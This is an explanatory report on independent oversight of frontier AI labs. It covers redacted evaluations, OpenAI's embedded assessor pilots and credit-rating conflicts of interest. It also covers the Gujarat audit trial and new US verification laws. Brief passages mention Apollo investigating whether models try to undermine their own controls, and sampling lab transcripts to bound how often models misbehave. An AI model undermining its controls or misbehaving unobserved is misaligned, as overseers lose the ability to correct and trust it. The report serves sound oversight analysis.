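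METR had read a private version of the August report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Its central estimate in the private version was a speed-up of just under two times. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was.

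Readers could not check most of METR's own evidence either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on redacted material. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another expert might have read it differently.

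By contrast, METR stated that, except where noted, no information redacted from its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was important to the report's conclusions. That report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Outsiders can examine its reasoning, but for the October assessment they mostly have to trust METR, which needs the lab's cooperation for its next review.

### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

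In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations that would send staff to work inside the company. Apollo Research, METR and the non-profit Transluce will assess how OpenAI's models behave and how well the company tests or monitors them. The fourth, Goodfire, studies models' internal workings, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

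The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own controls. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

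Apollo's right to publish what it hears is also limited. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it could also keep out a true account of a problem that left no written trace. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

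In early December, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot's scope so much that Apollo might be unable to reach a finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (quoted in Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but they know about the dispute because Apollo had secured the right to explain its working conditions publicly. If the contract had been confidential, they might have seen only a thin report.

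Outsiders may also get a first look at OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described full safety cases as a goal and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. In November, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company said the embedded assessments complement its safety cases.

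According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will see safety case documentation during a six-week pilot that starts in early December. They will spend most of that time on OpenAI's alignment tests, so they won't fully review the safety cases. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

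Apollo's work resembles a level 2 audit in its four-month length and its access to training records. But a level 2 auditor would also examine the company's practices more broadly and interview staff across departments, and these pilots are too narrow for that.

### Why labs restrict access and what can be done about it

Labs have good reasons for some of these limits. Rivals could copy a training method, and thieves could use a description of the lab's security. Details of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon are dangerous in themselves. Privacy law protects some training data, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information. An auditor who works for several labs could carry secrets between them. Anthropic said it redacted METR's October assessment to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

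Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that other industries use to show secrets to outsiders. Auditors can work at the lab's offices on monitored devices, or divide the audit so that nobody sees everything. Companies negotiating a merger use "clean teams", whose members see confidential data but take no part in decisions where they could exploit it. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, can let an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's material. OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

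These arrangements answer the objection about leaks, but a lab can still choose what goes into the secure room. If a rater draws 300 transcripts at random from a complete log and finds no misbehaviour, the rater can conclude with 95% confidence, using the rule of three, that the rate of misbehaviour in the log is below about 1%. If the lab chooses the 300 transcripts, the rater cannot infer any limit on the rate in the rest of the log.

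A rater can look for undisclosed models by adding up the computing power used by the disclosed ones and comparing it with the lab's total. A large gap could mean the lab has trained a model it did not disclose. This accounting is technically difficult, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take the figures on trust. Protected channels for whistleblowers are an easier way to learn what the lab left out.

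### A checklist for sorting the evidence

Before grading, a rater should sort each piece of evidence into verified facts, lab statements and unknowns, because a lab's statement can be honest and still wrong. Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. According to a blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then had to revise an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse. A rater who had relied on Anthropic's word during those months would have credited the company with protection it didn't fully have.

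| Question | Verified fact | Lab statement | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tested model the one in use? | The rater compared the two versions | The lab said they were the same | Nobody compared them |
| Do the filters cover all use of the model? | The rater checked filter records against a random sample of traffic | The lab's framework promises full coverage | The lab keeps no such records |
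| How often do models misbehave inside the lab? | The rater drew transcripts at random from a complete log | The lab supplied the transcripts | Some use of the models leaves no log |
| Does the lab follow its release procedure? | The rater checked decision records and interviewed staff of its own choosing | A manager described the procedure | The lab refused the interviews |
| Does the lab have other dangerous models? | Known models account for the computing power used | The lab supplied a list | The rater saw no computing records |
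| What do the redactions hide? | The rater read the passages and can say whether they affect the grade | The lab described them in general terms | The rater has no idea what they contain |

A rater should treat another evaluator's finding as verified only for the things that evaluator checked. The rater should also record why each unknown is unknown. If the lab refused access without an adequate explanation, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. The rater should then lower the grade. If nobody has yet found a way to measure something, the lab is not at fault, but the rater still can't give the lab credit for it.

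## Deciding who chooses and pays the rater

A rater who wants evidence from inside a lab needs the lab's cooperation and often its money. Around 1970, credit rating agencies began to take both from the borrowers they rated. Their experience shows what a rater gains from this arrangement and how it can distort the ratings.

### Why borrowers came to pay for their own ratings

From 1909 until about 1970, agencies mostly sold their ratings to investors. Bush's *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* gives two reasons why they switched to charging borrowers. First, once an agency had published a rating, people who hadn't paid could photocopy it or infer it from the price of the bond. Second, agencies that worked for investors had only public information, and their ratings were no better than other measures of risk, whereas a borrower who hired an agency would show it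 confidential figures.

Issuer-pays, in which the party being rated chooses and pays the rater, solved both problems. Investors could see the ratings for free, and borrowers paid for them because informed investors would pay more for their bonds. By 2011, issuers paid for 99% of outstanding ratings from agencies recognised by the US regulator. The model was also very profitable, and Moody's profit margin reached 49% in 2017.

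Public scorecards of AI labs are in roughly the same position as credit rating agencies were before 1970. Anyone can read the grades without paying, and the raters work mostly from public material. A scorecard publisher that wants more information has the same reason to approach the labs as the agencies had to approach borrowers.

No single borrower mattered much to an agency's income from ordinary corporate bonds, but a few large banks arranged many of the CDOs. A bank that kept returning with new deals could take the next one to a competitor, or use one agency's favourable view to press another. Research by He, Qian and Strahan found that larger issuers received more favourable ratings on their mortgage securities, though these issuers may also have differed in other ways. An evaluator of frontier labs has even fewer potential clients. With about ten labs in the market, it could lose a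 tenth of its possible business by offending one.

### Shopping and catering

Rating shopping means asking several raters for their views and hiring the one with the most favourable. It can inflate ratings even if every rater is honest. Suppose 70% of a CDO deserves an AAA rating, and two agencies independently estimate the share, each equally likely to say 65% or 75%. Each agency is right on average. But a bank that sees both estimates and hires the more generous agency will get 75% three times out of four, so the average published figure is 72.5%. With three agencies, the average is 73.75%.

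Rating catering occurs when a rater loosens its own standard to match a more lenient competitor. In the same example, an agency that had estimated 65% would raise its figure to 75% to keep the business. Both agencies might then publish 75%, and an investor would wrongly take their agreement as confirmation.

Investors can allow for shopping if they know which agencies the bank approached, and US rules now require that disclosure. Disclosure doesn't help with catering, because the agency has already changed its rating.

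Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2012), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tested the two explanations on 2,790 CDOs. Between 1997 and 2007, 84.7% of the money in AAA tranches rated by Moody's or S&P was in tranches rated by both, whereas banks should often have dropped the stricter agency if shopping were the main problem. Among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, the two ratings were identical for 96.3% of the money. CDOs rated by both agencies also performed worse than those rated by only one of them.

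The agencies disagreed about the risk. Griffin and colleagues had both agencies' assumptions for 724 CDOs. On the same deal, the agencies' default probabilities differed by 30.3% on average and their default correlations by 57.6%. In a single model, these differences would have changed the size of the AAA tranches by 8.9%, and the differences between the agencies' own models did not cancel this out. Yet the published AAA tranches were usually the same size.

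S&P seems to have closed the gap with Moody's by allowing more AAA than its own model did. When Moody's assumptions allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P added about 4% to its model's result. It was also more likely to make an upward adjustment when Moody's had made one. Griffin and Tang found adjustments of this kind in their earlier study, but here S&P's adjustments follow a competitor's position.

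The agency that had been more pessimistic about a CDO at the start later downgraded it further than the other did, so its doubts contained real information that it had left out of its rating. This counts against the innocent explanation that S&P learned something from Moody's more favourable view, because S&P's original doubts should then have done little to predict later downgrades.

The study is a preliminary draft, and its CDOs were not randomly assigned to one agency or two. Banks may have sought two ratings for deals that were harder to sell, which would help explain why those deals did worse. Benmelech and Dlugosz found the opposite, with more downgrades among securities that had a single rating, but their data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. Another study, quoted by Mandel (2020) in *Credit Rating Agencies*, found much higher losses on mortgage securities with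 a single rating, but only below AAA. Shopping and catering probably both occurred, with catering more important for AAA ratings, which most of the money depended on.

The European Union has responded by requiring two ratings, and it also makes issuers of some products change agencies periodically. Bush regards both rules as feasible ways to reduce conflicts of interest. The CDO data gives little support to requiring two ratings, since most AAA-rated CDOs by value already had them. For the same reason, two favourable reports from evaluators a lab hired are not necessarily twice as much evidence as one.

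### Comparing issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings

A few credit rating agencies still charge investors rather than issuers, so researchers can compare both kinds of rating for the same company. Strobl and Xia compared one agency of each kind and found that the gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The two agencies may have used different methods, but that alone would not obviously produce this pattern.

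Xia found that competition from Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, improved S&P's corporate ratings, especially for companies that outsiders found hard to assess. Becker and Milbourn found that competition from Fitch, which borrowers pay, worsened ratings from Moody's and S&P. The effect of a new competitor therefore seems to depend partly on who pays it.

Griffin and Tang also compared two teams inside one agency. One team rated new CDOs and dealt with the banks that brought them, while the other monitored CDOs the agency had already rated. The first team used more favourable assumptions, the second was more accurate, and the difference between them predicted later downgrades. The monitoring team may have known more because it looked at the deals later, but the comparison still suggests that some people at the agency were capable of a better judgement.

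Having investors pay the rater also creates conflicts of interest. Mandel, an economist at the Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, notes that investors like a cautious rating when they buy a bond, because it lowers the price. Afterwards they prefer the agency to be slow to downgrade, because a downgrade makes their portfolio look worse. Banks and insurers have another reason to want high ratings when regulators let them hold less capital against highly rated debt. An investor who benefits from a high rating is not a reliable check on the rater.

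The nearest equivalent of investor-pays for a preparedness rating would be charging the businesses that use a lab's models. Free-riding would be worse than it was for bonds, because most of the people a catastrophe would harm are not customers and would pay nothing.

### Would ratings improve if the fee disappeared?

Defenders of issuer-pays say the ratings served their main purpose even in the crisis. Mandel combined Moody's and S&P's records for mortgage securities and CDOs that they had rated by 2006, and followed those securities for ten years. The higher the initial rating, the lower the share that defaulted. He also argues that agencies protect their reputations and publish their methods, and that investors demand extra interest on bonds whose ratings look inflated.

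But a ranking can be correct even when every grade in it is too high. Suppose 10% of AAA securities and 60% of BBB securities default. The ranking is correct, but anyone who bought the AAA securities as nearly riskless has been misled. A scorecard of labs has the same weakness, and the public can't respond to a grade that looks generous by demanding extra interest, as bond investors can.

*Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) reports a more awkward finding for critics of the fee. It examines S&P's ratings from July 2007 to June 2009, when there were almost no new subprime securities to compete for. Sales of new subprime bonds had fallen from $509 billion in 2006 to $27 billion in the second half of 2007, and then to virtually nothing. If fees alone had kept ratings high, S&P should then have cut its ratings to realistic levels.

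S&P had cut its ratings on many subprime bonds, but not far enough. In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS predicted that 292 of the 400 subprime bonds in a set of market indices would lose some principal. S&P still rated about a third of the 292 investment grade, including 24 that it rated AAA. In July, the UBS analysts named 257 bonds that they expected to lose everything, and all 257 eventually did. S&P rated 39 of them investment grade at the time.

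Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to do better, and that the issuer-pays model contributed indirectly because for decades it let the agency make money without being good at judging credit. He proposes requiring agencies to earn part of their income by selling research to investors, who would stop buying it if it was poor.

Lucas wrote some of the UBS research himself, and choosing a forecaster who turned out to be right makes S&P look worse. S&P also had reasons to be lenient even without new subprime fees. It still rated other securities for the same banks, and a steep downgrade would have meant admitting that the original rating was wrong. Moody's committee kept the CPDO ratings for a similar reason. Still, market prices supported the UBS forecasts, so S&P had good public evidence that its ratings were too high.

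Taking away the fee therefore removes one reason to be lenient, but it doesn't give the rater the ability to judge well or a reward for doing so. An evaluator that takes no money from AI labs can still do careless work, and it may never find out if nobody repeats the tests.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed how auditors were chosen and paid, and checked their work. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure the pollution. As safeguards, the rules required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, allowed it to strike off those that filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

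Audit prices suggested that these safeguards weren't working. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random for a new system with four parts:

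- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

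The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the engineers secretly repeated readings at a sample of these plants too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under the two systems.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look less suspicious than very low readings. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors.

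Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations in the group with the new system, according to a separate survey about six months after the last audits. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for large violations.

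The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with re-checks. A randomly assigned auditor who was paid too little would still have to skip measurements. Duflo and colleagues also found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own, though this evidence did not come from the random assignment.

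Rotating raters may not solve the problem on its own. Gujarat used to require plants to change auditors every three years, but they could replace one lenient auditor with another.

### What would carry over to AI labs

Pollution is much easier to re-check than preparedness, because a second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney, but nobody can re-measure a lab's probability of catastrophe. A second team could still check many of the findings behind a grade, for example by running the same attacks on a model's filters or drawing a new sample from the same log. The lab would have to keep the tested version of the model available, since a different result from an updated model would prove little.

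Re-checking even a minority of findings can deter a dishonest or careless rater. If a second team repeats a random 20% of findings, the chance that it catches at least one of k false ones is:

1 − 0.8^k

If a second team repeats a random fifth of the findings, the chance that it repeats at least one false finding is 20% when the report contains one, 67% when it contains five and 89% when it contains ten. The team is therefore likely to catch a rater who exaggerates throughout a report, but will probably miss one who slants a single crucial judgement. It should always repeat the findings that decide the grade, along with a random sample of the rest.

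The second team should also have no reason to be lenient toward the first. The colleges in Gujarat were licensed for a different class of plant and could not compete for these audits. A university laboratory or a government institute might play that role for AI.

Random assignment is harder to apply to AI labs because few evaluators are qualified. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI evaluation. Suppose three organisations can carry out a particular audit, but one has advised the lab and another employs several of the lab's former staff. Excluding those two for conflicts of interest leaves only one candidate, so the choice can't be random.

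### Dependence without a fee

An evaluator that accepts no payment may still need the lab's permission to do its next evaluation. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them future access, even if the lab never threatens them. In Gujarat, the law required plants to submit an audit every year or risk closure. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading labs' industry body, says its members use third-party assessment "where appropriate".

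*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers a more precise way to look for this dependence. It separates control over a test's design from control over what the test runs on, such as computing power, funding and access to the model. Computing credits from a provider count as only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. A foundation grant counts as the evaluator's own while it lasts.

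Adan and colleagues applied this to twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the resources never achieved more than partial independence. This follows partly from the definitions, which count the ability to keep an evaluation going as part of independence. Their questions are still useful to a rater of labs. Can the evaluator choose what to test without the provider's approval? Can it publish its findings, attack the model without risking its access, and continue when the next model comes out?

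For embedded assessments like the pilots at OpenAI, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous access on terms agreed in advance, with the lab giving its reasons whenever it refuses a request. An evaluator with a continuing right of access may have less to fear from writing a critical report. But evaluators who work beside a lab's staff for months may come to see things as the staff do. Psychological research cited by Duflo and colleagues suggests that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are more hopeful, since the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed.

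Staff also move between labs and the bodies that judge them. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, OpenAI's former policy chief, Miles Brundage, founded AVERI, an institute that aims to set standards for AI audits. Someone who has worked at a lab knows which documents exist and which questions are awkward, but may also have friends there, own shares in the company or hope to return. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. Long cooling-off periods would further reduce the small number of qualified people, so a rater might instead keep former employees off the team that grades their old company and disclose any shares they hold.

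Advice creates a different problem, because a rater that helps write a policy may later have to score it. SaferAI helped write G42's framework and later scored it. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 38% on risk governance, second only to Anthropic. The high score may mean that the advice was good, but a company that hires its rater as an adviser can also learn exactly what earns a high score, much as banks did from the rating agencies' software. US law restricts the other services that auditors and credit rating agencies can sell to the companies they judge. A rater of labs could follow the same rule or, where it has already given advice, ask an outsider to score that company.

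### What the AEF-1 standard does

In December 2025 eight evaluation organisations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. Evaluators need adequate access, computing power and time, and they must control the scope, the methods and how they present their results. They must also describe their methods openly and deal with conflicts of interest.

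SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, says it asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, takes no funding for other assessments, and states in every public report which arrangement applied. Payment never depends on the result. Developers can point out confidential information before publication, but they cannot redact a finding because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio removes something, it states whether the removal materially affects the conclusions.

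These rules make it harder for a lab to buy or suppress a particular result, but do less to constrain its choice of evaluator. A lab can still invite the organisation it expects to be mildest, and that organisation can honestly report that it received no money. AEF-1 also presupposes, as Adan and colleagues point out, that the evaluator already has enough access to do the work, so it does not help an evaluator that the lab never invited.

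A lab could help close this gap by publishing the name of every evaluator it approached, the terms it offered and which evaluators declined. This would work like the disclosure rule for credit ratings. It would expose shopping but not catering, in which an evaluator quietly softens its standard to get invited.

Governments are still deciding what to require. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators at least signal potential conflicts of interest. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* asked experts what independence requirements the EU should set for outside evaluators.

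### Other ways to pay

Philanthropy and payments from labs currently fund AI evaluators. Each of the main alternatives removes some pressure on the rater but leaves or creates another.

| Who pays | Pressure it removes | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The lab, through a fund that assigns the rater | The lab can't reward leniency with more work | The fund's managers must judge which raters are good |
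| All labs, through a levy | No single lab's payment matters to the rater | The industry may lobby to keep the levy small |
| An insurer | The payer loses money if the grade is too generous | The insurer's losses stop at the policy limit |
| The government | The rater doesn't need the industry's money | Ministers may want a favoured company to do well |
| A foundation | The rater needs money from neither labs nor ministers | Grants end, and donors may have interests of their own |

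The most detailed proposal, from *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), combines the first two rows. Companies would have to pay into a fund. One public or private body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed administrator would collect the money, then choose and pay an evaluator for each job.

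Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan for the assessment. The administrator would first reject evaluators that lacked the expertise or security for the job, then compare prices. Where several qualified, it would rotate the work or hold a competition. The company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not choose its own. The fund would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages, with nothing extra for a favourable result or a long list of failures. It would also hold a reserve for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

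This resembles the Gujarat system, but with competition and rotation instead of a lottery. Mandel objects to random assignment partly because agencies would have no reason to do good work if they were picked regardless of quality. The proposal answers this by giving more work to evaluators whose past work stood up to review. His other objection is that somebody has to decide who is good enough to stay on the list. This is harder to answer, because for catastrophic risk there may be no failures to judge them by.

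Kalkar and colleagues point to existing bodies as models, but none is an exact match. US public companies pay compulsory fees to the board that oversees their auditors but still hire the auditors themselves. Drug companies have paid fees towards the US regulator's reviews of new medicines since 1992, but the reviewer is a public agency. In Britain, the financial regulator can order a "skilled person" review of a firm at the firm's expense, and either the regulator or the firm may appoint the reviewer.

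The cost would be modest for the largest labs. If a thorough audit cost $5 million a year, ten audits would cost $50 million. For a company that barely met California's $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer, $5 million would be 1% of revenue. Kalkar and three colleagues suggest a sliding scale, with smaller companies paying less. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have some interest in a well-funded evaluation industry, though that is no reason to think the design is wrong.

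Brundage and colleagues see promise in having insurers pay the rater, since insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk. But this incentive is weakest for the worst outcomes. An insurer with a $1 billion policy limit pays the same whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion, and $1 billion is roughly where California's definition of catastrophe begins. Raters paid by insurers might therefore grade labs carefully on ordinary cyberattacks and much less carefully on epidemics. Compulsory cover would give insurers more business but wouldn't change this incentive.

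Public funding avoids this limit and already supports the largest evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. But a government may also be a lab's customer, or may regard the lab as a national champion. Mandel similarly worries that a government that chose credit rating agencies could press them not to downgrade its own debt.

Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend any payment model because there is so little evidence on how well the alternatives work. The Gujarat experiment is the best reason to favour a central fund with assigned raters and re-checks, although it took place where the truth was easy to measure and the regulator could punish violations. A fund that only changed who paid, without re-checks, would have the problem Lucas describes.

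Labs could try a version of this before any law requires it. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, which began with $130 million for six years. Meta cannot take the money back if it dislikes a decision, but the board depends on Meta to add money to the trust. Several labs could set up a similar trust for evaluations, with trustees who choose the evaluator and hire a second team to repeat some of the work.

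A rater working alone can at least collect its fee in advance, as New York's attorney general required credit rating agencies to do in 2008, so that the lab cannot withhold payment over a poor grade. The rater's contract should also guarantee access for a fixed period that covers the lab's next major model, whatever the findings of the first report.

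## Deciding what legal weight the grade carries

A rater faces more pressure when the law rewards a good grade. For decades, US financial rules made highly rated bonds cheaper to hold, so investors had reason to want a high rating even if they doubted it. California and Connecticut have now given AI verifiers a legal role, and a bill in Congress would go further.

### How US rules created demand for high ratings

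In 1936 the federal bank regulator barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. Regulators of insurers and pension funds later adopted similar rules. In 1975 the SEC let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds. It accepted ratings only from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", beginning with Moody's, S&P and Fitch, so that brokers could not rely on a new agency that gave high ratings too easily. The SEC recognised few others, and by 2000 mergers had left only the original three.

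From 2002, the capital a US bank had to hold against a pooled security also depended on the rating. The basic requirement was 8% of the security's value, multiplied by a risk weight.

| Rating | Risk weight | Capital needed for $1 billion of securities |
|---|---|---|
| AAA or AA | 20% | $16 million |
| A | 50% | $40 million |
| BBB | 100% | $80 million |
| BB | 200% | $160 million |

Ordinary home loans had a risk weight of 50%, so a bank with $1 billion of them needed $40 million of capital. If it swapped them for AAA securities backed by the same kind of loan, it needed only $16 million. The swap freed $24 million of capital even if the bank's own analysts thought the rating was wrong.

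The law professor Frank Partnoy argued that credit rating agencies were selling "regulatory licences" as well as information. Investors who need the licence have to keep using a careless agency that they could ignore if they only wanted information. A new agency with better methods couldn't attract them unless the SEC recognised it.

Legal privileges alone don't make ratings inaccurate, since corporate bond ratings had them too and proved fairly accurate. The privileges were more dangerous for CDOs, where investors wanted the grade and nobody had the data to show it was wrong.

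### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed

After the crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required federal agencies to replace credit ratings in their rules with their own standards of creditworthiness. The SEC did not remove one of its last references to ratings until 2023. Bank regulators replaced the risk weights above with a formula based on the quality of the pool, the share of loans in serious arrears and the tranche's position. The Act did not bind state insurance regulators, who still rely on ratings for many bonds.

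The Act also made agencies easier to sue. Investors could now bring a fraud claim by setting out facts that strongly suggested an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate a security. Congress repealed an exemption that had protected agencies when a borrower quoted their ratings in a prospectus.

The agencies responded to the new liability by refusing to let borrowers quote their ratings. SEC rules required prospectuses for asset-backed securities to disclose ratings, so new sales of these securities stalled. Within days, SEC staff allowed Ford's finance company to leave the ratings out, and later extended this permission indefinitely. The agencies largely escaped the new liability as a result. The biggest settlements over pre-crisis ratings, $1.375 billion from S&P in 2015 and about $864 million from Moody's in 2017, did not depend on the new provisions.

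Senator Al Franken proposed a more direct remedy, in which a board would choose the agency that gave each new structured security its first rating, so the bank could not shop for a favorable one. The Senate approved this 64 to 35, but the final Act sent the idea to the SEC for study. The SEC reported in 2012, held a public discussion in 2013 and never adopted the system. Assigning raters reduced false reports in Gujarat, but the approach remains untested in US finance.

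Later research gives little support to the idea that liability makes ratings more accurate. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Act, and found that the agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings (speculative grades for companies that did not default within a year) after it passed. Investors also learned less from their downgrades. The agencies may have been protecting their damaged reputations as well as avoiding lawsuits, and the study does not cover CDOs. But a rater of AI labs could protect itself in the same way, by giving every lab a poor grade.

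Replacing the agencies did not remove the demand for lenient treatment either. In 2009, state insurance regulators stopped using ratings to set capital requirements for home-mortgage securities and instead hired the investment firm PIMCO, which had no issuer to please, to estimate the losses. The new rules still favored insurers, because they required capital for expected losses but almost none for unexpected ones. Becker, Opp and Saidi found that insurers then became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets.

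### SB 813 and AB 1405 in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI verification on 9 September 2026. In August, AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reported that one of them, SB 813, had failed. The essay described a version that would have protected certified developers from lawsuits, which is not the version that became law.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the earlier drafts. In the first AI version, a company could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a private body had certified its model. A later draft replaced this defence with a presumption that the company had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. Legislators then dropped the presumption too.

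According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The clause mentions only that an audit took place, not whether the lab passed. A lab could cite an audit as evidence of care, but an injured person might use it to show that the lab knew about a weakness.

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for independent verification organizations, or IVOs. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. No company has to hire an IVO. IVOs may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO that take into account misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses.

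The second law regulates auditors more widely. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), after 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law without registering with the same agency. Registered auditors can't assess their own work or assign an audit to anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. The final law stops auditors from seeking or negotiating a job with the company only while the audit is under way. An earlier draft would have barred them from joining the company for 12 months afterward.

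Registration shows that an auditor has supplied certain information and accepted these rules, but not that the state has tested the auditor's competence. The state must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. A group probably needs to register if it sells assessments of whether labs have the controls that SB 53 requires, but probably not if it publishes a general scorecard on its own initiative.

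Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she saw the laws as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. If she is right, the modest weight of an SB 813 audit could grow without any change to the statute, because insurers or large customers might start to demand one.

### Connecticut's pilot and the federal bill

Connecticut's AI law, passed in spring 2026, goes further than California's. According to AI Frontiers, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot. Their certificates will help companies in court but not fully shield them. A certificate with legal value is worth buying even from a careless verifier, and developers would typically choose and pay the verifier.

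The most detailed scheme is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would make verification compulsory for labs with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Smaller labs that had spent at least $1 billion and had revenue above $50 million would need only a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own safety frameworks.

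| | SB 813 | AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Law | Bill |
| Who approves the verifier? | California's Government Operations Agency | The same agency, through a register | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
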